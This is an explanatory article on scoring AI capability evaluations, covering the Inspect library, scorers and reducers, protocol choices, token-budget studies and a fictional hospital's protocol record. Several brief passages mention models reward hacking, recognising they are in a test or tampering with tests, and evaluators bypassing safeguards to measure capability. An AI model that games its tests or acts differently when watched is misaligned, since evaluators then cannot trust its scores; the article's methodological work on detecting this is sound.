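# Standardised scoring of AI capabilities, and how to rate the evaluation that produced the score

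## What a capability score is and what an evaluation library does

A capability score is a number that summarises how well an AI model did on a set of tasks, such as the share of a few hundred chemistry questions it answered correctly or the share of hacking exercises it finished. An evaluation consists of the tasks, the procedure for giving them to the model and the rules for marking the results. An evaluation library is software that loads the tasks, runs the model on them, marks the outputs and keeps the logs. To test a second model, a researcher usually only has to change the model's name.

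Inspect is a widely used library of this kind. The UK government's AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, built it and announced its public release on 10 May 2024. In the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), officials named three areas that Inspect could test: core knowledge, ability to reason, and autonomous capabilities (roughly, what a model can get done by itself over many steps). They hoped for "a consistent approach to AI safety evaluations around the world". Later that month, in the institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), its then chair, Ian Hogarth, reasoned that AI needs coordination across borders and institutions, and that open-source software is one way to get it.

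The code was public shortly before the announcement. The version history on the library's download page, the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), starts on 3 April 2024, and the Institute dates its notice of the open-sourcing 21 April.

### From a question to a score

An Inspect evaluation consists of a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset holds the questions or tasks, called samples in Inspect and items in most of the field. Each item pairs an input with a target, the answer that the evaluation's author regards as right. The solver gets an output from the model, and the scorer gives that output a value by comparing it with the target.

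The UK AI Security Institute's *Standard Scorers*, a page of the current documentation, contains about the smallest possible evaluation. Its dataset has one item, with the input "What is the capital of France?" and the target "Paris". Its solver, `generate()`, sends the question to the model and collects the reply. Suppose the reply is "The capital of France is Paris". The scorer, `match()`, checks by default whether the reply ends with the target, ignoring capitals and spaces. This reply does, so the item counts as 1. The usual summary figure, or metric, is accuracy, the proportion of items answered correctly, which here is 1.0. With a thousand questions, the same steps would be repeated for each one, and accuracy might be 0.83.

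Suppose a second model writes "Paris is the capital of France". The answer is correct, but it doesn't end with the target, so `match()` marks it wrong and accuracy is 0. Another built-in scorer, `includes()`, looks for the target anywhere in the reply and would mark both models correct, but it would also accept "Lyon, and certainly not Paris". The author could instead tell the model to end with only the answer, but the score would then partly measure whether the model follows the format. The software works as designed in all these cases. Changing the model, dataset, solver or scorer can change the score.

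The same three parts apply to all the areas in the 2024 announcement, as the worked examples in the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* show. SimpleQA, a benchmark (a fixed, named set of items) of short factual questions, tests knowledge. The answers are free text, so the scorer passes each one to a language model for grading. HellaSwag tests reasoning. The model reads the start of an everyday scene and picks the most plausible continuation from a list, so the scorer only has to check a letter.

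The example for autonomy is a capture-the-flag exercise, a security puzzle in which the player explores a computer system to find a hidden string of text. Here the solver is an agent, a loop in which the model reasons, issues a command, reads the result and repeats. It runs inside an isolated container where it can do no damage. One version allows three attempts at an answer and caps the conversation at 30 messages. The scorer is as simple as the one for the capital of France, since it checks whether the flag appears in the agent's submitted answer. Most of the difficulty is in the solver, where the author's choice of tools, attempts and limits can decide whether a capable model succeeds.

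### A score for the model and a measure of the evaluation

The government's announcement offered testers a way to "produce a score based on their results". That score measures the model. The announcement included no way to measure the quality of the evaluation, which depends on whether the questions are sound, whether the solver gave the model a fair chance, and whether the scorer accepted the right answers. This is easy to miss because a bad evaluation can produce a score with as many decimal places as a good one.

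The current documentation covers parts of the second question. Most of the tools in the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* concern statistical uncertainty. Inspect can report a standard error, which indicates how much an average would vary across different samples of similar items, and a confidence interval, set at 95% by default. Neither accounts for faults in the items or the marking, so the interval doesn't widen if, for example, a tenth of the answers in the key are wrong.

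Inspect can also calculate Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how far several judges agree when they mark the same outputs. Alpha is 1 when they agree completely and near 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. A low alpha is a good reason to distrust the marking, but a high alpha doesn't establish that the marking is correct, because judges with the same blind spot will agree even when they are wrong.

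A third kind of information is about missing scores. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* describes a run of four items. The model gets one right and one wrong, the scoring code crashes on the third, and on the fourth the grading model returns output that the scorer can't read as a verdict. If the run continues, Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5, because only two items count. The log also lists two scored samples and one unscored, and records the crash separately. If the third item had failed earlier, while the model was still working, and the researcher had turned on the option to score unfinished work, Inspect could have marked it wrong and reported one third. A reader who sees only the accuracy can't tell which of these happened.

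Scanners are programs that check transcripts (the full records of runs) for problems. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scanners* lists refusals, broken test environments, models that recognise they are in a test, and reward hacking, in which a model earns the score without doing the task as intended. By default, Inspect writes the findings to a separate directory, so a score of 0.6 stays 0.6 even if a scanner finds a broken environment in a fifth of the runs. A researcher can add a scanner to the task as an extra scorer, which puts its result beside the main score, but someone still has to interpret the two together.

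None of the metrics in *Scoring Metrics* combines these into one figure for the quality of an evaluation. Inspect does let an author nominate a "headline metric", but that is the number to display for the model. I would not expect a simple formula to fill the gap, 

since there is no obvious exchange rate between a wide interval and a broken container. People who rate benchmarks have done so outside the library, with criteria of their own.

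### Reliability, validity and comparability

Reliability is how consistently a repeated measurement gives the same result. If someone steps on a bathroom scale twice in a minute and it reads 70 kg and then 74 kg, the scale is unreliable. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may answer a question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. Inspect lets a researcher run the full set of items several times, with each repetition called an epoch, and averages the results by default.

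A perfectly repeatable test can still give a misleading score. A candidate will get much the same mark on the written part of a driving test two days running, but full marks don't show that they can park. Validity is how well a score supports a particular claim, so the same score can be more valid for one claim than for another. For example, one of Inspect's sample datasets includes questions such as how to store passwords securely. A high score on it is decent evidence that a model can give advice about passwords, but much weaker evidence that it can secure a server.

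Two scores are comparable if a difference between them reflects a difference between the models. Two accurate 10-kilometre times don't show which runner is faster if one ran on a flat track and the other over hills. A flaw that shifts every score by the same amount preserves the ranking, but one that affects some models more than others can distort it, as it did for the model that put "Paris" at the start of its sentence.

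Running two models through the same library removes many of the differences in how they are tested, but not all. In Inspect's `model_graded_fact()` scorer, the model under test grades its own answers by default. Two models that take the same test from the same file will therefore have different graders unless the researcher names one grader for both.

A score can also depend on the library's version. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026), a release of 6 October 2026 fixed two scorers that had awarded full marks whenever the target reduced to an empty string. Three days later, the developers corrected the order of text and images in some prompts and warned that the baselines of affected evaluations might shift on a rerun. Readers therefore need to know the library version and settings behind a score before they compare it with another.

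### The libraries before Inspect

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that began as an online volunteer community, tried to make evaluations consistent before Inspect existed. It had published its lm-evaluation-harness by 2021. Research groups were then testing models with their own code and prompts, which made it hard to reproduce published results or compare results on the same benchmark. The harness gave them one shared implementation of many benchmarks.

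In 2022, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models introduced HELM, the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, because developers chose which benchmarks to report and some prominent models had no test in common. The team ran 30 models on the same core set of tests under the same conditions. It also reported qualities besides accuracy, including calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness and toxicity.

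The harness has much the same structure as Inspect. lm-evaluation-harness' *Scoring and Metrics* describes three steps: score each response against the reference answer, reduce repeated attempts at an item to one value, and aggregate the values into a single number. But the two libraries can put the same multiple-choice question to a model in different ways. The harness typically compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers, and reports accuracy both with and without a correction for answer length. Inspect's standard multiple-choice solver shows the model the options and has it choose a letter. HellaSwag accuracies from the two libraries are therefore not automatically comparable.

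Inspect's design included tools and agents from the start. The institute's April 2024 notice listed tool use and multi-turn dialogue among Inspect's features, and a test of autonomy needs both.

### Inspect in late 2026

The UK AI Security Institute now develops Inspect with Meridian Labs, a company with the library's creator, JJ Allaire, among its founders. Version 0.3.287 came out on 31 October 2026, at least the eleventh release that month. In September the download page still classed the software as a beta. *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, a post the institute published in June 2026, reported more than 240 contributors to the code. The post introduced a guide to the infrastructure a library doesn't supply, such as computing power and safe places to run untrusted code.

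The ready-made evaluations are in a companion collection, Inspect Evals. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* introduced it with dozens of evaluations, developed with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. The collection had more than 70 by the time of the paper *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025), and it now has more than 200. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, maintains it. According to the release page for the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (23 November 2026), the maintainers accept code only from contributors they have approved in advance, and they ask anyone else who finds a fault in an evaluation to send logs that demonstrate it.

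Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, dropped its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect. Its *Apollo is adopting Inspect* cites secure sandboxes for agents and the developers' quick answers to questions. Manifund's *Inspect Evals* lists the research organisation RAND and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as users of Inspect Evals. That page is a request for $50,000 from the team then running the collection, which had a reason to make the list impressive.

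METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, is probably the most telling example of a switch to Inspect, because it already had a working system of its own. It built Vivaria in 2023 but now recommends Inspect for new projects (METR's *Vivaria*). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR moved its own evaluations to Inspect and also overhauled its tasks, adding 73, removing 15 and updating 53, for a total of 228. The removals and updates generally addressed confusing descriptions, tasks that were easy to reward-hack, and errors in the scoring functions. A new library would not have exposed these faults, because it would have run the tasks as faithfully as the old one did, so METR had to find them by checking the tasks.

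## Deciding what to measure and what to hold fixed

An evaluation's protocol is the full set of choices behind its score: the items, prompts, settings, tools, budgets and marking rules. The researcher has to work out which protocol would answer their question.

Governments have published two guides to this work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the first public draft of its guide, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US, Japan and the EU, completed the other guide, *Best Practice*, in July 2026. The Network wrote it for third-party evaluators (testers outside the companies that build the models). It builds on NIST's guide and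 still links to the January draft, not to a final version.

### The decision, the construct and the benchmark

Suppose Northfield, a fictional hospital group, wants an AI agent to fix bugs in its appointment-booking software and is choosing between two models, A and B. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), summarises advice from AISI's French counterpart to start by asking what decision the work will inform, for whom, and what results would change the next step. If Northfield would buy the cheaper model whatever the test showed, it could skip the test. If it would buy neither model when both fix fewer than 40% of the bugs, the test has to be accurate around 40%, and distinguishing 85% from 90% matters much less.

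The next step is to define the construct, which is the capability the test is meant to measure. "Repairing a reported bug in existing code without breaking anything that worked" is specific enough to test, while "good at coding" is too vague. The specific definition also makes clear that the score won't cover designing new features. The Network also advises evaluators to measure the parts of a construct separately. If the agent has to find the bug as well as repair it, a low score could come from a weakness in either skill, and Northfield would need to know which.

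Northfield next has to choose a benchmark. It could use SWE-Bench Pro, a public set of real software engineering tasks, or 200 old bugs from its own records. Northfield could check its SWE-Bench Pro results against published scores. But developers may have trained their models on public items, which would raise the scores without making the models better at Northfield's bugs. The old bugs are also closer to the construct. But Northfield would have to write and check the tests that mark each repair, and the Network's guide doesn't cover building a benchmark from scratch.

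A program can check whether the repaired software works, but it can't easily check whether a colleague will be able to read the new code. An evaluator who has already decided to automate the marking will tend to drop the readability requirement, often without noticing. The Network therefore treats automation as a decision to make explicitly, and advises checking a sample of automatic marks against human ones. According to the summary of the NIST draft in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), automated benchmarks work best when tasks are structured, verifiable and stable over time. Bug repair fits that description fairly well, unlike comforting an anxious patient.

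### Identical conditions or the best conditions

Northfield now has to decide whether A and B should attempt the bugs under the same conditions or under conditions suited to each. Two cyclists in a time trial present a similar choice. If both ride the same bicycle with the saddle at the same height, the procedure is equal, but the taller rider may ride well below her top speed. If each rides a bicycle that fits, the trial shows how fast each can go, but part of the difference between their times may come from how well the bicycles were fitted.

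Something similar happens with prompts. Suppose A scores 60% and B scores 45% with a prompt written for A, and rewriting the prompt for B raises B's score to 62%. If Northfield's staff will write one prompt and never revise it, they will experience the 15-point gap. If a security agency wants to know what a criminal could do with B, the 45% is badly misleading, because the criminal would rewrite the prompt for B.

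The Network resolves this by separating the marking of outputs from their generation. The marking should always be comparable, with the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every model. How far to standardise the generation (the prompts and settings) depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. This seems right to me as far as it goes: 

a shared marking scheme doesn't stop any model from showing what it can do, whereas a shared prompt might. The line between marking and generation does blur in places. If a model may submit ten answers and only the best one counts, the rule changes what the model does as well as how the evaluator marks it. It is safest to treat such a rule as part of the marking and keep it the same for everyone.

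When evaluators give each model its best conditions, the scores also depend on how much effort they put into elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings until a model shows the capability in question. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and says that methods often transfer poorly between models. It also cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. With effects this large, if an evaluator spends two months on A and an afternoon on B, the difference in scores will mostly reflect the difference in effort.

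A fair comparison of best efforts therefore has to put the same effort into each model, for example by trying the same number of prompts on the same practice items. AISI's checklist helps because it requires a baseline and a pilot study, and researchers report the techniques that failed along with those that worked. Readers can then see how much of a score came from the model before tuning and how much the tuning added. When the budget allows, publishing results under both shared and tuned conditions is better still.

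### Why the final items have to stay unseen

The items used for tuning shouldn't be the ones that produce the reported score. The Network recommends splitting the items into three separate sets. An exploratory set of perhaps two to five items lets the researcher try things by hand and see how the model behaves. A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, is for comparing prompts and settings. The remaining 20–30% form the final evaluation set, which the researcher doesn't use until tuning is over.

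Choosing a prompt by its score on the final items inflates the reported score. Suppose a researcher tries 20 equally good prompts on the same 100 final items, and each prompt gives the model a 60% chance of solving any item. The 20 scores will vary around 60% by luck, with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. The highest of the 20 will on average be nearly 1.9 standard deviations above 60%, so a researcher who picks that prompt will report about 69%. On 100 fresh items, the same prompt would score about 60%.

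The calculation assumes that the results for different prompts are independent. In practice a hard item tends to stay hard whatever the prompt, so the inflation is usually smaller than calculated. The researcher's own learning also inflates the score. If someone at Northfield notices that many of the final bugs involve the change to summer time, they might add "check the clocks" to the prompt. The score will go up, but it will be weak evidence of how well the model will handle next year's bugs. Comparisons between models also become unfair, since a model that got 20 tries will look better than an equal model that got one.

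The three-way split leaves few items for the final score. With 200 bugs, Northfield would have about 50 in the final set. If a model solved half of them, its score would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, compared with about 4 if the final set held 150. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the practice sets usually matters more. If Northfield only wants to tune one shared prompt, it can reasonably keep 50 bugs for practice and 150 for the final score, as long as it records why.

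### Settings that change the score

The wording of a prompt can affect a model's performance even when the meaning stays the same. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on tests of 14 models, reports that agents often handled real technical failures, such as a service timing out, but struggled when the instructions were rephrased. A researcher who tests only one wording can't tell whether a model that fails would have succeeded with another.

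Sampling settings control how a model picks its next word. The best known is temperature, and raising it makes unlikely words more likely to appear. Setting it to zero removes most of the randomness, but the way a provider groups requests together can still change an output. The Network therefore recommends making several attempts at each item as well as recording the settings. The Princeton researchers would go further and make repeated runs a basic requirement. They point out that two agents can both succeed 70% of the time, while one always fails on the same tasks and the other fails on different ones each run. Northfield could give the tasks the first agent is known to fail to a human programmer, but it would have to check everything the second one did.

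Reasoning effort determines how much a model works through a problem before it answers. More effort generally raises both the score and the cost, especially in fields such as advanced mathematics. The setting is hard to equalise across companies because their scales differ, so the same label doesn't guarantee the same amount of reasoning. A study that AISI published in June 2026 (discussed below) used "xhigh" for Anthropic's models and "high" for OpenAI's.

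Tools can change what an evaluation measures. A model that works out a long sum with Python is demonstrating a different skill from one that does it unaided, although both may be worth measuring. Internet access is the riskiest tool to give a model, because the model may find the answers to a public benchmark online. Smith reports that the NIST draft singles out internet access as an especially consequential choice. Northfield's agent needs a command line to run the booking software, but it doesn't need the web.

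Readers often overlook the provider, meaning the company that runs the model and sells access to it. Several providers may offer nominally the same model, but one may accept only shorter inputs, or may have stored the model's numbers at lower precision to save money. The Network's remedy is to run the exploratory items and compare the results with the developer's published scores. Five items are too few for this comparison, and a larger public benchmark would work better. A model whose accuracy had dropped from 80% to 60% would still get at least four of the five items right about a third of the time.

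Safeguards are measures that developers add to stop a model from giving dangerous help. With safeguards on, a refusal normally counts as a failure, so a low score in a hacking test may only mean that the model declined. That score is the right one for measuring what the public can get from the product. To measure what the model could do for somebody who bypassed the safeguards, the evaluator needs a version without them, or has to try to bypass them and report how. Northfield will use the ordinary product, so it should leave the safeguards on.

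### What happens when models get a larger budget

That leaves the token budget, which limits how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model can read and write while it works on an item. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish an agent that runs out of tokens halfway through a repair from one that has no workable approach, because both fail the item.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), by the AISI researchers behind the June study, measured how much this matters. Inference compute is the computing power a model uses when it runs, rather than during training. The main experiment tested six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model attempted up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks, working inside the same simple agent, which the team built in Inspect.

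The models could work far longer than usual. When a run grew too long for a model's memory, the model summarised the earlier part and carried on. It could submit up to 999 answers, but the run stopped if three in a row meant the same thing. In half the runs the model learned whether each answer was right, and in the other half it learned only that it had been saved. Every model had five runs per task in each condition.

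The table compares each benchmark's usual budget with the study's cap. The gains are averages across the models and both feedback conditions.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap in the study | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge in many fields | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
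| TerminalBench | Tasks on a command line | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 (benchmark's own points) |

The study raised token budgets by different amounts on different tests, so its results don't establish that extra tokens help with mathematics but not with software. FrontierMath's budget grew tenfold, while SWE-Bench Pro's didn't quite double and TerminalBench's grew by little more than a third. The software tests already had large budgets, so the study had less room to add to them. HealthBench is more surprising, because its score hardly moved even though its budget grew more than 600-fold.

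McFadyen and colleagues also drew on earlier AISI data from two hacking tests in which the models always received feedback on whether they had succeeded. On the first, a set of 71 capture-the-flag exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. On the second, a single simulated attack with 32 steps called The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest of the five, Sonnet 4.5, levelled off apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability, while the newest, Mythos Preview, levelled off near the maximum score.

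Some of these gains depend on generous marking. A run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, so a model could give a dozen answers to an exam question and get full credit if one was right. This is reasonable for software, where a user can run the tests and keep the version that works, but much less reasonable for a medical question from somebody who doesn't know the answer. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench. Telling the model whether it was right also raised the gain from the larger budget on Humanity's Last Exam, from 8.3 points to 15.5.

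The FrontierMath scores come from only 12 tasks, so one or two problems could change them a lot. The team also used samples of tasks and unusual budgets, so its absolute scores are not comparable with published ones.

### The gap between models depends on the budget

A larger budget helps some models more than others. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. The gap between older and newer models therefore looks smaller at a small budget than at a large one.

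To find out why, McFadyen and colleagues looked at individual tasks in the five main benchmarks and the capture-the-flag set. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two separate runs. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks and solved those tasks more consistently on all but HealthBench, but they used fewer tokens on only four. So the progress came mostly from solving harder tasks more reliably, and a test with a tight budget misses progress on the tasks that take longest.

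The gap between newer and older models can also shrink if the evaluator splits the same number of tokens across ten shorter runs instead of one long one, and gives credit if any of them succeeds. At the full budget, this raised the average success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where the researchers had converted the marks to pass or fail. The gains on the other three benchmarks were between 3 and 6 points. On all five, newer models tended to benefit less, and three of the later models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run. With just six models these trends are only suggestive, but they suggest that a single figure for the gap between two models can mislead, because the gap depends partly on how the evaluator divides the tokens.

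### Why a curve is better than one score

This is the main reason why McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve, with the token budget along the bottom and the success rate up the side. The curve is simple to make. Suppose an agent has five runs at a bug with a cap of 10 million tokens. It succeeds after 0.4 million, 0.9 million, 3 million and 8 million, and fails once. Its success rate is then 40% at a budget of 1 million, 60% at 3 million and 80% at 10 million. The evaluator only has to do the runs once, at the largest budget, and can read off the smaller ones. (This assumes that a model wouldn't work differently if it knew it had less to spend.)

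Suppose model A fixes 50% of Northfield's bugs at 1 million tokens and 52% at 10 million, while model B fixes 40% and 65%. A test at 1 million tokens would favour A and a test at 10 million would favour B, and both results would be accurate. Plotting each model's score against the token budget shows where B overtakes A, and Northfield can then choose according to what it is willing to pay per bug. The same token budget can cost more with one model than the other, though, because companies charge different prices per token.

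The end of the curve is informative as well. The researchers compared the score at the cap with the score at half the cap and expressed the difference as a rate:

growth = (score at cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

Growth is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model goes from 60.0% at 5 million tokens to 60.6% at 10 million, the growth is 0.6 / log₁₀(2), or about 2 points. The team described growth below 1 point as weak. Above 1 point, the score at the token cap is better read as a minimum than as the model's limit. Even a flat curve only shows that more tokens don't help in this setup, and a better agent might still score higher.

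Producing these curves costs money. On SWE-Bench Pro, the last 14 million tokens per run raised the score by about 0.3 points. A sensible compromise would be to try a few practice items at a very large budget, see roughly where the improvement stops, and set the cap for the full test a little beyond that. For tracking progress over the years, the researchers recommend comparing old and new models over the same wide range of budgets. For safety, both ends of the range matter. The low end indicates what almost anyone could do with a model, and the high end indicates what a rich and patient attacker could do.

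### National institutes still test differently

One complaint about the national AI institutes is that they test models differently, so when two results conflict, a reader can't tell whether the institutes disagree about the model or only ran different tests. The problem exists even within a single institute. AISI spent two months standardising elicitation experiments across its own teams.

The Network exists partly to fix this. Its members met in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) announced their preliminary agreement in February. When the full guide came out in July, AISI said agreement between the institutes should make evaluations easier to compare.

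The guide can only do part of that job. It lets evaluators choose how to generate the outputs based on their purpose, so two institutes can follow it faithfully and publish very different scores. One might test a model with its safeguards on and a budget of a million tokens, to see what the public can do with it, while another might remove the safeguards and allow 50 million. The guide also doesn't cover tests of agents, where the budget often matters most, although the members plan to turn to those next.

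Some of the differences exist for good reasons. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with NIST's AI centre (now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence). Scale's Max Fenkell argued that governments need their own tests because models adapt to widely available ones. The company has kept the data private, which protects the questions but prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

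The procedure doesn't have to be as secret as the questions. Canada's institute has argued for as much openness as possible, except for details that would help somebody misuse a model or would spoil the test. Institutes could also do one run under shared conditions alongside their other tests. At the very least, an institute or a hospital group can publish a record of its protocol.

### A protocol record

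This is how Northfield might record its evaluation on one page. All the details are invented.

| Choice | Northfield's record |
|---|---|
| Decision | Buy model A, model B or neither. Buy neither if both fix fewer than 40% of bugs at 3 million tokens per attempt. |
| Construct | Repairing a reported bug in existing code without breaking other functions. Excludes new features and readability. |
| Items | 200 past bugs from the booking system, which Northfield has never published. |
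| Split | 4 exploratory, 46 tuning, 150 final, at random. Reason for the large final set: there is only one shared prompt to tune. |
| Conditions | The same for both models. |
| Prompt | Version 7 of 10. It had the best average across both models on the tuning items. The other nine are on file. |
| Sampling | Each provider's default temperature; three attempts per bug. |
| Reasoning effort | "High" for both, with a note that the two companies' scales may differ. |
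| Tools | Command line and Python in an isolated container. No internet. |
| Token budget | 10 million per attempt, including input, output and reasoning. Report a curve, with figures at 1, 3 and 10 million. |
| Submissions | One per attempt, with no feedback from the hidden tests. |
| Provider | Each developer's own service. Exact model versions and dates are in the log. |
| Provider check | 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, under the developers' published settings. Investigate any large difference from their scores. |
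| Safeguards | On, as in normal use. A refusal counts as a failure, with a separate count of refusals. |
| Scoring | The same hidden tests for both models. A bug's score is the average of its three attempts. |
| Broken runs | Repeat any attempt in which Northfield's own equipment fails, and report how many there were. |
| Software | Inspect 0.3.287; evaluation code 1.0.0. |
| Transcripts | Keep all of them. Read 30 per model, mostly failures, and scan the rest for tampering with the tests. |
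| Permitted claim | "Under these conditions, the model fixed this share of a sample of Northfield's past bugs." |

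## Turning model outputs into a score

Northfield scored each bug as the average of its three attempts. Other rules would have produced a different percentage from the same attempts. In Inspect, a reducer combines the scorer's values for repeated attempts at an item, and then a metric summarises the items.

A scorer usually returns a letter: C for correct, P for partly correct, I for incorrect or N for no answer. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* reference page, Inspect converts these to 1, 0.5, 0 and 0 by default, and accuracy is their average. A wrong answer therefore counts the same as no answer. Some scorers return a number instead, such as the share of an agent's steps that succeeded.

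### How each kind of scorer fails

Scorers that compare text are fast and cheap to run, but they can misgrade an answer because of its wording, as the "Paris" example showed. The number-matching option in `match()` ignores currency symbols and thousands separators, so "$1,200" matches 1200. It doesn't ignore the percent sign, because 60% could mean 60 or 0.6. An answer of "60%" will therefore fail against a target of 60 unless the evaluation's author lists both forms.

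UK AISI's *Scorers* lists a built-in scorer, `f1()`, that gives credit for words the answer shares with the target, so it can give a high score to a wrong answer. Suppose the target is "aspirin is not safe" and the model writes "aspirin is safe". Every word of the answer is in the target (a precision of 1), and three of the target's four words are in the answer (a recall of 0.75). The F1 score is 2 × 1 × 0.75 / 1.75, or 0.86.

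The `math()` scorer can treat 1/2 and 0.5 as equal. It has a time limit, and UK AISI notes that other work on the same computer can slow it down. If it runs out of time while reading an answer, it marks the answer wrong, so a busy machine could in principle lower a model's score.

Multiple choice avoids most of these problems, but its main weakness is guessing. A model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest from four options will score about 62.5%.

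For programming tasks, the evaluator usually runs the model's code against a set of tests. Inspect's built-in list has no scorer for this, so evaluators write their own. The wording of the code doesn't matter, but the tests only cover the cases their author thought of. If the task is to find the median of a list and every test uses an odd-length list, code that fails only on even-length lists will get full marks. Tests can also be so strict that they reject correct code, for example by requiring an error message that isn't in the task description.

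Inspect can also chain scorers with `cascade()`, which tries the cheap ones first and calls a language model only if they don't accept the answer. This saves money, but it relies on the cheap scorers never accepting a wrong answer. If `includes()` ran first and the target was "Paris", the answer "Lyon, and certainly not Paris" would pass without the language model being called.

### Combining several attempts

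Suppose a model attempts each of five items three times, and gets 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0 attempts right on the respective items. These 15 results can give four different scores.

| Rule | Inspect reducer | Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | `mean` | 46.7% | How often does a single attempt succeed? |
| Majority | `majority` | 40% | On what share of items is the model right more often than not? |
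| At least one success | `pass_at_3` | 80% | What share of items can the model solve in three tries, if somebody can tell which try worked? |
| All three succeed | `pass_k_3` | 20% | On what share of items does the model succeed three times out of three? |

A second model with 3, 3, 1, 0 and 0 correct attempts would have the same average and majority score, but it would solve 60% of the items at least once and 40% every time. The first model is better for someone who can check the results and try again, such as a programmer with good tests or an attacker probing a system, while the second is better for someone who needs the same task to work every time.

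Inspect's majority rule applies to the marks, not the answers. If a model answers "Paris" twice and gives three different wrong cities, "Paris" is its most common answer. But the item counts as wrong because only two of the five marks are correct.

To estimate the chance of at least one success in k attempts, an evaluator can make n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the successes, c. The estimate is called pass@k:

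pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all failed. The fraction is therefore the share of selections with no successes. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 77.8%.

Pass@k gives an unbiased estimate if the attempts are independent. A simpler method is to calculate 1 − 0.8⁵ from the 20% success rate, which gives 67.2%. Its results are too low on average because the success rate is itself only an estimate.

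The matching estimate for k successes in a row is C(c, k) / C(n, k). In the five-item example, the average chance of at least one success in two attempts is 66.7%, and the average chance of two successes is 26.7%. The gap between the two figures widens as k grows, so a published "pass" rate is hard to interpret without its k. A single Inspect run can report several of these figures.

### When there is no usable answer

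Models sometimes refuse, run out of time or crash their container, and the evaluator needs a rule for each case. Refusals normally count as failures, as in Northfield's record, but UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes a setting that records them as errors.

Under the rules in UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, a run that reaches its limit on time, messages or tokens ends early, and the scorer nearly always marks it incorrect. By contrast, the first crash stops the whole evaluation by default, but the researcher can choose to tolerate some crashes.

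The UK AI Security Institute advises counting an answer as wrong if the model under test ignores the requested format. The score excludes items that crash or receive an unreadable verdict from the grading model, as in the four-item run described earlier.

These rules can change a score substantially. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 items right and 20 wrong. Of the other 20, it refuses 8 and runs out of time on 5, while 4 crash and 3 get an unreadable verdict from the grader.

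| Items left out of the score | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None; all 20 count as wrong | 60/100 | 60.0% |
| Crashes and unreadable verdicts | 60/93 | 64.5% |
| Those and refusals | 60/85 | 70.6% |
| Those, refusals and time-outs | 60/80 | 75.0% |

The 64.5% row follows Inspect's usual treatment if the run continues after a crash. Leaving out crashed items is reasonable if they resemble the rest, but often they don't, because long and difficult tasks give a container more time to break. Dropping those tasks makes the test easier.

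Rerunning crashed items is usually better, but it can inflate the score. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns that if a bug affects only certain inputs, those inputs get extra attempts. If an agent succeeds on 40% of its attempts, fails on 30% and crashes on 30%, one retry after each crash would raise its success rate to 52%. Retries are safest when the cause of the crash has nothing to do with the agent, such as a network failure.

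Repeated attempts can also hide missing scores. If one of two attempts at an item is correct and the other has no score, Inspect's default average for the item is 1, and the summary shows zero unscored items. The researcher has to look at the individual attempts to find the missing score.

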